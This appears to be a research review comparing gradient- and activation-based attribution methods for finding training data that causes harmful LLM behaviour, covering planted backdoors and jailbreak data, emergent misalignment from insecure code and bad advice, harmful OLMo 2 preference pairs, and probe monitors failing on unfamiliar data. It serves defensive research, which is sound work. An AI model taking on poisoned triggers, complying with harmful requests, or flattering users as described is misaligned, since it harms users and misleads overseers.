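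The choice of test cases also inflates these scores. A developer investigating a misbehaving model usually has the model's own harmful answers, but DATE-LM uses answers from the same collection as the planted data. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers as the test cases, gradient methods that had scored nearly 1 on JailbreakBench dropped to between 0.002 and 0.007, which is no better than chance. They blame noisy gradients from the model's answers. They didn't report the same check for RepSim, so their results don't show whether RepSim also fails.

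### Influence functions against a toxicity filter

Large web datasets contain toxic text that nobody planted. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025) trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic completions. Deleting up to the top 10 per cent of documents and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half the data lowered it by 33 per cent and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

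A toxicity classifier did better on the same model. Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace every document the classifier flagged. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 completions and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores fell from 0.557 to 0.339, a drop of 39 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it also graded the completions.

They then subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones, because the documents that EK-FAC scored as highly influential often contained many common words unrelated to toxicity. They also scored individual tokens and selected from the top 1 per cent and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of all tokens. Ignoring these tokens when training Pythia-410M gave an average maximum toxicity of about 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the classifier filter.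 Penalising them reduced it to about 0.14.

The 0.30 result is the fairest comparison because ignoring tokens is closest to what a filter does. It suggests that EK-FAC can find toxic influence that a classifier misses. But one approach removes tokens and the other removes whole documents, so a classifier applied to short passages might do as well. The paper doesn't test RepSim or a probe, so it doesn't show whether EK-FAC beats representation-based scores.

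### What does finding the planted examples prove?

A method can pass a planted-data test without estimating influence, as Wildguard's high scores confirm. The test counts an example as correct if it belongs to the planted class, and a method can find such examples directly by measuring resemblance.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues work out what a similarity score does estimate. Let φ(x) be the hidden state for a text x, and add a simple linear output f(x) = w · φ(x) on top of it, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Now take one training step of size η that raises this output on training example z. The coefficients change from w to w + ηφ(z), so the output on a test case q rises by:

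η φ(q) · φ(z)

For this artificial kind of training, the dot product of the two hidden states therefore equals the influence of z, up to a constant. But real training follows the gradient of the loss, which includes an error signal that the artificial step leaves out. Detecting a planted class doesn't test whether this omission matters.

A planted-data test can also count influential examples as errors. Sindlinger and colleagues found that highly ranked examples were usually relevant to the test case but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. They cite an experiment on 15 grammatical patterns in which researchers looked only at sentences without the pattern, all of which a planted-data test would have counted as errors. Deleting the most influential of these sentences lowered the model's accuracy more than deleting the same number at random.

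A good defence of planted-data tests is that the planted examples do cause the behaviour. Li and colleagues' mixture, for example, made Llama-2-7B comply with nine in ten harmful requests. In the RepT experiments, compliance rates were 0.5 to 11 per cent for models trained on clean data and at least 99 per cent for those trained with the harmful examples. The "TY" backdoor never worked on the clean models and worked at least 99 per cent of the time on the poisoned ones. For a developer who wants to remove the cause, finding the whole planted class would be enough, even if the method found it by resemblance alone.

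This defence works for the class as a whole, but it doesn't show which members did the most harm or how many could stay in the data harmlessly. It is also weaker for DATE-LM, where the planted data had a smaller effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ToxicChat examples raised the attack success rate from 32 to 41 per cent, so most of the unsafe behaviour occurred without them.

Better evidence comes from retraining models using each method's ranking, and it doesn't all favour one family. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. On the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks, RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence methods' selections, and the methods tied on arithmetic.

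DATE-LM's results, by contrast, favour gradient similarity over RepSim. In its factual task, half the training examples about each of 20 entities gave a consistent wrong answer, such as Canada instead of Italy. On Llama-3.1-8B, RepSim and gradient cosine similarity each placed about 63 per cent of the responsible examples in their top 50. Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained, and repeated questions that the model had always answered wrongly. The retrained model still gave the planted wrong answer 20 per cent of the time after RepSim's deletions, but only 1 per cent of the time after gradient similarity's. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.2-1B, at 28 against 10 per cent, and negligible on Pythia-1B.

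The toxicity task shows a similar mismatch. Using the version without look-alikes, Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top 30 examples and retrained. Deleting LESS's picks left a lower attack success rate than deleting RepSim's or Wildguard's in all nine combinations of model and collection. Yet on the 8B model, RepSim had found the planted data almost perfectly, and LESS had not. With ToxicChat, the rate fell from 41 per cent to 29 after RepSim's deletions and to 23 after LESS's. LESS's result is below the 32 per cent for a model trained with no planted data, so LESS may also have removed ordinary chats that weakened the model's refusals.

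These retraining results are noisy. Judging by the reported percentages, each rate comes from only 50 or 150 responses. On JailbreakBench, deleting RepSim's top 30 examples, nearly all of them unsafe, apparently raised the 8B model's attack success rate from 60 to 74 per cent, which is hard to explain except by chance. Jiao and colleagues don't report random deletions for comparison. Still, the pattern is consistent across nine out of nine cases, which suggests that the method that best finds the planted class isn't always the one whose deletions help most. Gradient-based scores aren't guaranteed to identify the most helpful deletions either, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

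## What happens when the harmful data and the harmful behaviour lie in different domains?

In most planted-data tests, the harmful examples resemble the harmful answers they cause. In emergent misalignment they may not, since a model trained on vulnerable code can start recommending crimes to users who never mention code. Projection scores seem to lose accuracy on such data, while the best gradient-based score remains accurate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Kowal and colleagues, which don't establish whether the distance between domains causes the loss of accuracy or whether using gradients prevents it.

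### Four half-flawed datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four synthetic datasets. In each, half the responses were sound and half were flawed. The flawed opinions answer survey questions with conspiracy theories and invented statistics. The flawed medical advice includes telling a diabetic that skipping every third insulin dose might help the pancreas recover. The insecure code puts users' input straight into database queries, which lets attackers run their own commands. The GSM8K mistakes are faulty solutions to school maths problems, such as one that doubles a number it should halve.

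Kowal and colleagues trained the models on each dataset for one pass with LoRA. A language-model judge then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The researchers ranked the training examples separately with Vector Filter, Projection Difference, influence functions and Concept Influence. They deleted examples from the top or the bottom of each ranking, retrained the model and had the judge score it again.

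The projection scores used the original model. The gradient-based scores used the fine-tuned model and the five of its answers that the judge had rated highest for the trait. (Using only the single highest-rated answer made little difference.)

For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection scores beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, using a fraction of the compute. But on GSM8K mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient-based scores. Kowal and colleagues conclude that projections work well when the training data resemble the evaluation conversations, and that gradients are more robust when the two differ.

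The other settings complicate this conclusion. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice, ahead of Concept Influence, and both beat influence functions on every dataset. For both traits in Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods that use a concept direction. Vector Filter did well there, especially at tracing sycophancy to opinions and medical advice. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so that combination can't be used to compare how well the methods trace misalignment.

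### Why a small subset can do more harm than the whole dataset

Insecure code barely affected Qwen either, with an "evil" score of about 1 after training on the full dataset. But when Kowal and colleagues trained the model on only the most influential examples, the score rose to about 10. Training on the top 10 to 20 per cent of the other datasets could also produce a much more "evil" model than training on the full dataset did. A developer who tests only a model trained on the full dataset could therefore miss how harmful some of the data are.

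The tenfold increase doesn't by itself show that the selected examples are worse than other insecure code. Half of the full dataset is secure code, which may counteract the rest, and a good ranking leaves it out. The size of the training set might also matter. Comparing the selected examples with an equally large random sample of insecure code would separate these explanations.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with other data. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5 per cent of the advice gave a slightly higher rate, so a smaller dataset can do more harm even when the full dataset has no good examples to leave out. Paulo and Jaburi also worked on Concept Influence, so the two studies aren't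 fully independent.

They then sorted the advice by its gradient-based scores, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The model trained on the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential group had a rate about 20 points lower. Since every group was the same size and contained only bad advice, the difference must come from the examples. The highest-ranked advice tended to be confidently absurd, such as telling a digital marketer to avoid all courses and post at random. One of the lowest-ranked answers recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. If insecure code varies in a similar way, some of the tenfold increase probably reflects worse examples.

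Deleting part of the advice had smaller effects. Deleting the most influential 20 per cent lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to 40 per cent, and deleting the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. The rate barely changed after deleting a random 20 per cent or the 20 per cent that the classifier Wildguard rated most harmful.

When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, Wildguard separated the two almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the 20 per cent of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than deleting Wildguard's top 20 per cent. This is good evidence that gradients can measure something that harmfulness labels miss. The experiments included neither RepSim nor a projection score, so they don't show whether activations would miss it too. The domain gap was also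 modest, since career advice is conversational and many of the test questions ask for advice.

### Do gradients win because they model the counterfactual?

Kowal and colleagues attribute the result on distant domains to a difference in what the methods compute. Gradient-based scores estimate how reweighting an example would change the model, whereas projections only measure how well the example's activations align with a trait before training. This explanation is plausible because projections ignore the kernel that links training on one text to activations on another, and that link is harder to guess when the texts are as different as a maths solution and a conversation about revenge.

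But the GSM8K results also point to a simpler explanation. Kowal and colleagues cite GSM8K as a case where Projection Difference can perform well even though Vector Filter fails. Neither score uses gradients, so Projection Difference's advantage must come from subtracting the projection of the model's own response.

The subject of a maths problem could affect the "evil" projection more than a mistake in the solution does, much as Vector Filter ranked the villain's monologue above the dangerous medical advice. A correct solution about soldiers sharing ammunition might have a higher projection than a faulty one about friends sharing sweets. Subtracting the projection of the model's own response to the same problem would remove most of the difference between subjects, without having to estimate the effect of retraining.

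Projection Difference partly accounts for the counterfactual, because comparing a response with what the model would have written gives some idea of what the model has left to learn. But it does not estimate how learning bad arithmetic would carry over to conversation. Concept Influence does, which may be why it kept its lead over Projection Difference on GSM8K.

Concept Influence's lead over the projections may have other causes. Concept Influence used the fine-tuned model and its worst answers to the evaluation questions, while the projections used only the original model and a general direction. The choice of target also matters. Influence functions differ from Concept Influence only in their target, yet they did worse than the projections on Llama, which suggests that modelling the counterfactual is not enough.

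One useful experiment would be to rank the GSM8K examples by −v · ∇ₐL(z), the score with the kernel set to the identity. This score keeps the exact gradient with respect to the activations but does not estimate how training on an example affects the model on other texts. If it matched Concept Influence on the same model, the kernel would matter little. If it did no better than Projection Difference, the counterfactual explanation would look much stronger.

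### How far apart are the domains?

Kowal and colleagues don't measure how far apart the domains are. They treat opinions and medical advice as close to the evaluation questions and GSM8K as distant, which seems reasonable, but the datasets also differ in other ways. A faulty solution about hair clips expresses no malice, and its mistake may be a single wrong operation in an otherwise normal answer. An "evil" direction might miss it even in the middle of a conversation. Subtle flaws and distant subjects occur together in these data, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

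The evidence also comes from only four datasets. If projections worked well on two of them for reasons unrelated to how close the data is to conversation, there would still be a one in six chance that those two were the closest to conversation. Testing two models and two traits gives more results, but they all rest on the same four datasets.

Part of the gap may be due to format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing training data from an advice-seeking format to a coding format, or the reverse, significantly lowered misalignment rates even though the content stayed the same. Rewriting one set of flawed examples in several formats would therefore be a good way to vary the gap, but it would also change the strength of the misalignment.

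The same study raises a doubt about using one direction for every dataset. Its researchers extracted a misalignment direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and removed it from the activations of another version trained on bad medical advice. This made the medical model more misaligned, whereas removing its own misalignment direction made it less so. If harm from code and harm from medical advice lie along different directions, a projection that ranks one dataset well may be useless for the other.

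Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that domains had more in common. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. From the differences in activations, he extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. When Nadaf kept the model's activations out of the extracted subspace throughout a fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Doing the same with a random subspace had no effect.

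This makes it more plausible that directions from the original model can carry information about code as well as conversation. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the subspace may cover more than a harmful persona. Neither study used its directions to rank training examples, and a direction that controls a model's behaviour can still be poor at ranking data.

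*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour yet be poor at identifying harmful data, even in medical advice, where projections are supposed to work. Epifano used the method from *Persona Vectors* to build a "reckless advisor" direction for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding it to the model's activations made answers 12.8 points more reckless, and subtracting it from those of a misaligned version made answers 9.2 points less reckless. But when the direction was used to separate 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice from an equal number of ordinary chats, the ROC-AUC was only 0.615.

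The direction tracked confident, concrete instructions rather than harm, and such instructions are common in ordinary chats. This doesn't contradict the result from Kowal and colleagues, who used a different direction and compared bad medical advice with good medical advice. Together, the two results suggest that whether a projection works depends on the choice of direction and the surrounding data, as well as on how closely the domains match.

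Gradient-based scores did little better on Epifano's mixture. Epifano deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained the model each time and measured how much less likely 71 misaligned answers became. Scores from a damped influence function correlated at 0.87 with the measured changes on the ten groups used to develop the methods, but at −0.05 on 20 new random groups. The correlations were 0.09 for EK-FAC and 0.28 for plain gradient dot products, both within the range expected from random scores.

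That test was probably too weak to identify a good method. A random group of 685 would contain about 343 pieces of bad advice, give or take 13, so the groups were nearly alike. Even the true labels correlated at only 0.04 with the outcome. The fall from 0.87 is still a warning against judging a method on the data used to tune it, especially since six of the ten development groups came from an earlier gradient ranking.

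The gradient-based ranking also did poorly in a more direct comparison. Epifano replaced the 685 highest-ranked answers with corrected ones and trained a new model, which lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5 per cent to 25.1. Correcting 685 random examples from the whole mixture lowered it to 25.7 per cent, and correcting the 685 that a language-model judge rated most harmful lowered it to 22.3. The gradient-based ranking had picked 159 harmless examples, while the judge had picked one. Attribution scores are not quite designed for this task, because they estimate the effect of deleting an example rather than correcting it. But deletion made little difference in these data regardless of the ranking, since removing a random half of the bad advice lowered the rate only to 26.3 per cent.

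### Matching insecure code to harmful conversation

Reddy and colleagues tested directly whether gradients connect code examples to harmful behaviour outside coding. They used 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, both from Jan Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment. They also used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure examples, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B.

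They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept only the answers that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned. They then used their SimpleLoRIF method to compare the gradient of every coding example with the gradients of these answers, and scored each example by its average similarity to all of them. If gradients capture the link between the code and the harm, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones.

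The scores tended to rank insecure code above secure code, with a ROC-AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. If the scores of secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width, insecure code would make up about 66 per cent of the top-ranked tenth for Qwen and about 96 per cent for Mistral, compared with 50 per cent in a random ranking. The Mistral ranking would therefore be useful for finding insecure examples, but the Qwen ranking would help only slightly.

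Reddy and colleagues report no activation-based score for this test. RepSim or a projection might do worse, which would support using gradients, but it might also do as well. They also didn't retrain a model after deleting the top-ranked code, so the test shows only that the scores separate two labelled groups.

Another problem with reading these results as attribution is that the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. A model that has just learned to write insecure code will assign secure code a lower probability, and training on secure code would tend to undo what it has learned. Since the same fine-tuning made the harmful answers more likely, undoing it should make them less likely. Secure examples could therefore get low scores partly because the model hadn't trained on them. Scoring unseen insecure examples would help test this. If they scored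 as high as the ones the model had trained on, the gradients would reflect the insecurity of the code.

The scores transferred unevenly between models. When the misaligned Mistral computed gradients for Qwen's harmful answers, the ROC-AUC was 0.832, almost as high as for its own answers. When the misaligned Qwen computed gradients for Mistral's answers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.247. Secure code then outranked insecure code in about three of every four pairs, so a developer who deleted the top of that ranking would mostly delete good examples.

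Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with bad advice. Rankings from different models correlated at about 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, but some correlations were negative on career and educational advice. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model could still guide the deletion of training data, but a model's own scores generally worked better. This counts against computing gradients on a smaller or more convenient model when the link between data and behaviour is indirect.

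### Should one compute scores before or after fine-tuning?

A developer who screens data before training can avoid a trial run by computing the scores with the original model, but this seems to make them less accurate on insecure code.

When Reddy and colleagues used the original models instead of the misaligned ones, ROC-AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.552 for Qwen and from 0.865 to 0.431 for Mistral. They conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers doesn't appear in the gradients until the model has become misaligned. This fits Mistral, whose original version ranked secure code slightly higher than insecure code. It fits Qwen less well, because the original model already had half of the misaligned model's small advantage over chance. An original 14-billion-weight Qwen coder reached 0.590, nearly as high as the misaligned 32-billion-weight model.

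The improvement after fine-tuning could also come from the problem with unseen secure examples, which doesn't arise with the original model. If so, the values before fine-tuning, which are close to chance, may better measure how well gradients link the two domains.

Nadaf's measurements on an original model are no more encouraging. He computed the first training step on insecure code and estimated how much it would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. He did the same with that code presented as teaching material, which usually doesn't cause broad misalignment. The code without the teaching framing had the larger effect on 69 per cent of 75 groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the two versions' shared effect.

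Ordinary chat data also had a higher cosine similarity to misaligned answers than insecure code did (0.0233 compared with 0.0192). A developer who ranked a mixture of the two by this score would probably delete chats first. Nadaf's comparison between insecure and educational code worked only because the code was identical. Real datasets rarely contain such matched pairs, and differences in content could easily hide a signal this small.

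It's hard to say how well these first steps predicted the behaviour that followed. After 375 steps, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned in the runs on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent in the runs on educational code. This is the reverse of the usual order, so the gradient difference didn't appear in the judged answers. With rates this low, its effect may also have been too small to detect.

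Other work suggests that scores from an original model can be good enough. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from models not trained on the target dataset remained informative across a range of tasks. The paper also points out that the linear datamodeling score can't evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint, so a method may not score higher for capturing what one fine-tuned model has learned. Reddy and colleagues themselves used an original Qwen model to build SafeTulu, a filtered instruction dataset, and suggest that a general loss of safety is easier to trace across models than the link between code and unrelated harm.

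Fine-tuning would also change what the Projection Difference score means. Before training, a faulty maths solution differs from the correct one the model would have written. After training, the model may make the same mistake, so the faulty example would score near zero and a correct example below zero. Faulty examples could still rank above correct ones, but that would depend on how thoroughly the model had learned the mistakes.

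Kowal and colleagues computed projections on the original model and gradients on the fine-tuned one, so their experiments don't separate the effect of the score type from the effect of the model version. They leave a systematic comparison of the two versions to future work. It would require computing all four scores on both versions, deleting each method's top-ranked examples and retraining. If projections from the fine-tuned model found the GSM8K mistakes, developers investigating a misbehaving model might not need gradients to trace the behaviour to data from another domain. If Concept Influence failed on the original model, its robustness would be little help to anyone screening data before training.

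## Where have probe and projection scores been enough on real post-training data?

Much post-training data is ordinary conversation, so the domain gap that hurt projection scores on maths problems may matter less there. On two public datasets, representation-based scores mostly outperformed the gradient-based scores they were compared with. On a third, every method failed for most of the behaviours tested, though a probe worked well for refusals.

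### Keeping the safest 5 per cent of OpenAssistant

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset of more than 10,000 branching conversations that people wrote and labelled. About 2 to 3 per cent of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, which has little ability to follow instructions, on the English part for one pass. They then used each method to rank all the examples by their estimated contribution to the "evil" trait, and trained a new model on only the safest part of each ranking. They measured each model's capability with MT-Bench, a test of instruction following over several turns.

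| Training data | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| Whole dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5 per cent by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Vector Filter kept the whole gain in ability, avoided 1.5 of the 1.8 points that full training added to the "evil" score, and gave the best results overall. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on the smallest subsets, though within the error bars, and better on subsets larger than 10 per cent of the data.

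All of these "evil" scores are very low; fine-tuning on openly malicious text can raise a model's score to 90. If the judge scored every answer either 0 or 100, the difference between 2.3 and 0.8 would amount to three answers in every 200. The standard error of that difference would be about 1.2 points with 200 answers per model, so chance could explain most of it, but only about 0.55 with 1,000 answers, which would make the difference fairly convincing. Graded scores would make both standard errors smaller. The gaps between attribution methods are probably smaller than the gap between filtered and full training, so the evidence that filtering helps is stronger than the evidence that any one method is best.

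The task was also fairly easy. A method that keeps only 5 per cent of the data has to find some examples that are clearly harmless, and about 97 per cent of them are. It could place half the toxic examples in the middle of its ranking and still succeed. Training on so little data should also change the model less, whichever examples are kept. The score of 0.8 should therefore be compared with that of a model trained on a random 5 per cent, not the one trained on everything. Still, a developer who wanted a capable model with little added harm would have got one from Vector Filter, without computing gradients for the ranking.

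### Harmful preference pairs in OLMo 2

During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. When a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused both before and after this training. When the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model still refused before the training but complied 95 per cent of the time after it. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire call such a formatting instruction a distractor, and they set out to find the preference pairs that had taught the model to comply.

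Their method compares two difference vectors, using activations from the model as it was before preference training. Let a(x, y) be the average activation at layer 20 for prompt x and response y. Then:

behaviour vector = average over 150 prompts of [a(x, y_after) − a(x, y_before)]

datapoint vector = a(x, y_preferred) − a(x, y_rejected)

Here y_before and y_after are the model's responses before and after preference training. The behaviour vector is the probe, and a pair's score is the cosine similarity between its datapoint vector and the behaviour vector.

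Subtraction suits preference data because the two responses share a prompt and DPO trains the model on the contrast between them. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation measures how crude the subject is and the second measures compliance. If the preferred response is at (5, 2) and the rejected one is at (5, −1), the datapoint vector is (0, 3), so the crudeness of the subject cancels out and only the difference in compliance remains.

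To check the behaviour vector before using it, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had a distractor, but hardly any more of those without one. So the vector captured the specific behaviour and not just a general willingness to do harm.

The prompts in the highest-ranked pairs mostly asked for explicit or insulting comedy, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. One asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each of the top five pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. The reverse was true of the bottom five, so the dataset included both pairs that favored compliance and pairs that favored refusal.

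Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, but slightly lowered the model's score on maths problems. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 63 per cent from deletion is better evidence for the attribution than the 78 per cent from swapping labels, because deletion adds no new training examples. Swapping labels adds thousands of examples that teach refusal, which could make a model safer even if the original pairs had not caused the problem.

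Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with an adapted version of LESS and with GPT-5-mini, which ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. Deleting 30,000 pairs by either ranking also reduced harmful responses, but by less than using the probe did. At the smallest removal size, apparently 3,000 pairs (1 per cent of the data), both alternatives reduced harmful responses more than the probe did.

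The judge may have fallen behind because, after the pairs with a large difference in toxicity, many of the rest probably have similar scores, which leaves their order close to random. Cosine similarity can still separate these borderline pairs. This wouldn't explain why LESS fell behind, since it also gives every pair a continuous score. Prompting the judge to consider instruction following as well as toxicity made no significant difference.

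Deleting whole sources produced the largest reduction, 84 per cent. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's preferred responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs, then deleted every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. This probably removed far more than 30,000 pairs. If all twenty models had contributed equally, about 37 per cent of pairs, or roughly 139,000, would include a response from at least one of any given four. Even so, the maths score did not fall significantly.

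Which four models were chosen depended heavily on the ranking method. The probe, a variant of it and two versions of the judge each produced a different set. The variant produced the most effective one. It compares a pair with each of the 150 difference vectors and keeps the highest similarity. The average vector may miss pairs that closely match one form of the behaviour but not the others.

### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

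The projection scores come from *Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues. According to Kowal and colleagues, that paper showed that trait directions can identify fine-tuning data that will make a model show the trait.

In a later study of Dolci, Goodfire's researchers tested a related kind of forecast by predicting, before any training, which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken. Their predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). According to the accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the method finds its candidates by running a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, on both responses in each pair. Statistical tests then pick out the features that differ most between preferred and rejected responses.

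Predicting the overall effect of a dataset is easier than ranking its examples, because errors on single examples can average out. The forecast can still reveal behaviours that few people would think to check, whereas a language-model judge finds only what it is asked to look for. For example, one cluster in Dolci consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses described the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model readily complied with such requests.

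The behaviours were harder to correct than to predict. Goodfire's interventions restored refusals of harmful requests, but they only partly reduced a new tendency to invent web links and did not fully remove a tendency to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. In its own account of the work, Ai2 (2026) says the team traced part of the loss of safety to individual pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5 per cent of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to plant traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. In their test, filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait was broad and diffuse. Changing the prompts, activations or reward during training worked more consistently.

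### Behaviours that filtering could not remove

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives the main evidence against filtering. The researchers fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common. These included using bold text, arguing both sides of a question, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples for each behaviour with a probe, an activation-based score, EK-FAC and a language-model judge, then deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained.

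Refusal was the only behaviour for which these deletions clearly beat random ones. The probe and the judge worked best for it, and the probe used much less compute. For most other behaviours, no method did better than random deletion. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 10 per cent of the data did not make the model reassure users any less.

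The scores may not have caused this. The model still picked up most of the behaviours when the researchers trained it only on coding problems, and stripping the bold markers from every training example did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned these habits during earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning into an assistant brings them out, in which case even a perfect ranking would have failed.

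By contrast, training on coding problems did not increase refusal, but adding the quarter of the data that the probe or the judge ranked highest did. This is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from examples of refusal.

In the successful cases, the researchers could name the behaviour, and the training data contained examples that showed it openly, such as a preferred response that complied with a harmful request. They also built each direction from chat responses similar to the data they scored. But these conditions are not sufficient. Reassurance is easy to name and to find in the OLMo 3 data, yet deleting the examples had no effect because the model could learn the behaviour without them.

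### How strong were the gradient-based rivals?

A score that takes little compute can look sufficient because the method it is compared with performs poorly. Goodfire's version of LESS used gradients from LoRA models trained on a random 5 per cent of the preference pairs, and it isn't clear that those models had learned to comply with harmful requests. If they hadn't, gradients from the fully trained OLMo 2 might have worked better, as gradients from misaligned models did on insecure code. LESS and the probe did, however, use the same 150 prompts.

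The influence functions in the OpenAssistant experiment used EK-FAC, a stronger method. Kowal and colleagues estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples by default and usually included only the attention layers, which they found worked about as well as the others and took less memory. A more serious difficulty is that their gradient-based scores start from the fine-tuned model's most "evil" answers, and a model with an average "evil" score of 2.3 out of 100 produces very few. The direction behind Vector Filter does not depend on finding these rare answers.

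The OLMo 3 researchers also ran EK-FAC. They tested all their methods on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats, using each method to delete 6,000 examples.

| Ranking | Share of risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based score | 68% | 6.1% |
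| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than filtering with the activation-based score, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of the difference between EK-FAC and random deletion is about 1.7 points, so their results are hard to distinguish. This is surprising, since EK-FAC is supposed to estimate influence. It may have missed the most harmful advice, or this version of EK-FAC may have worked poorly.

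The probes beat the gradient-based scores that researchers tried, which is what matters to a developer choosing among existing tools. But this doesn't show that gradients can't do better on such data. A good next test would be to apply Concept Influence to the OLMo 2 pairs with a fully trained model, using the same behaviour vector as Goodfire's probe. That would show whether gradients add anything when both methods have the same target.

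### What a direction requires

Building a direction for a behaviour requires knowing in advance what the behaviour is and having a source of contrasting responses. In the OLMo 3 work, a larger model, OLMo 3 32B, wrote responses intended to score very high or very low on a description of the behaviour. This is quick, but the direction may partly capture how the larger model portrays the behaviour.

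Goodfire used real responses from before and after preference training, which ties the direction to what the model learned. The team kept only prompts on which the model responded harmfully after preference training with the distractor present, and harmlessly in every other condition. This strict filter probably made the direction specific to the distractor. Including prompts on which the model also complied in other conditions could have blended several kinds of harm into the average.

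A direction built from a poor contrast can change the model's behaviour as intended but rank data by something else, as Epifano's "reckless advisor" direction did. A direction is therefore also worth testing on some of the data to be ranked.

Trait directions seem to last through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from OLMo 3 early in its pretraining. Adding these directions to the finished chat model's activations still shifted its behaviour towards the corresponding traits. This makes it more reasonable to score data with a direction from the original model, although the experiment tested steering the model, not ranking data.

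### When a probe meets unfamiliar data

Probes used as safety monitors can do badly on data unlike their training set. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent on held-out requests from the same datasets. But one probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 7.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 5.8 per cent of the harmless requests in another set, neither of which was in its training data.

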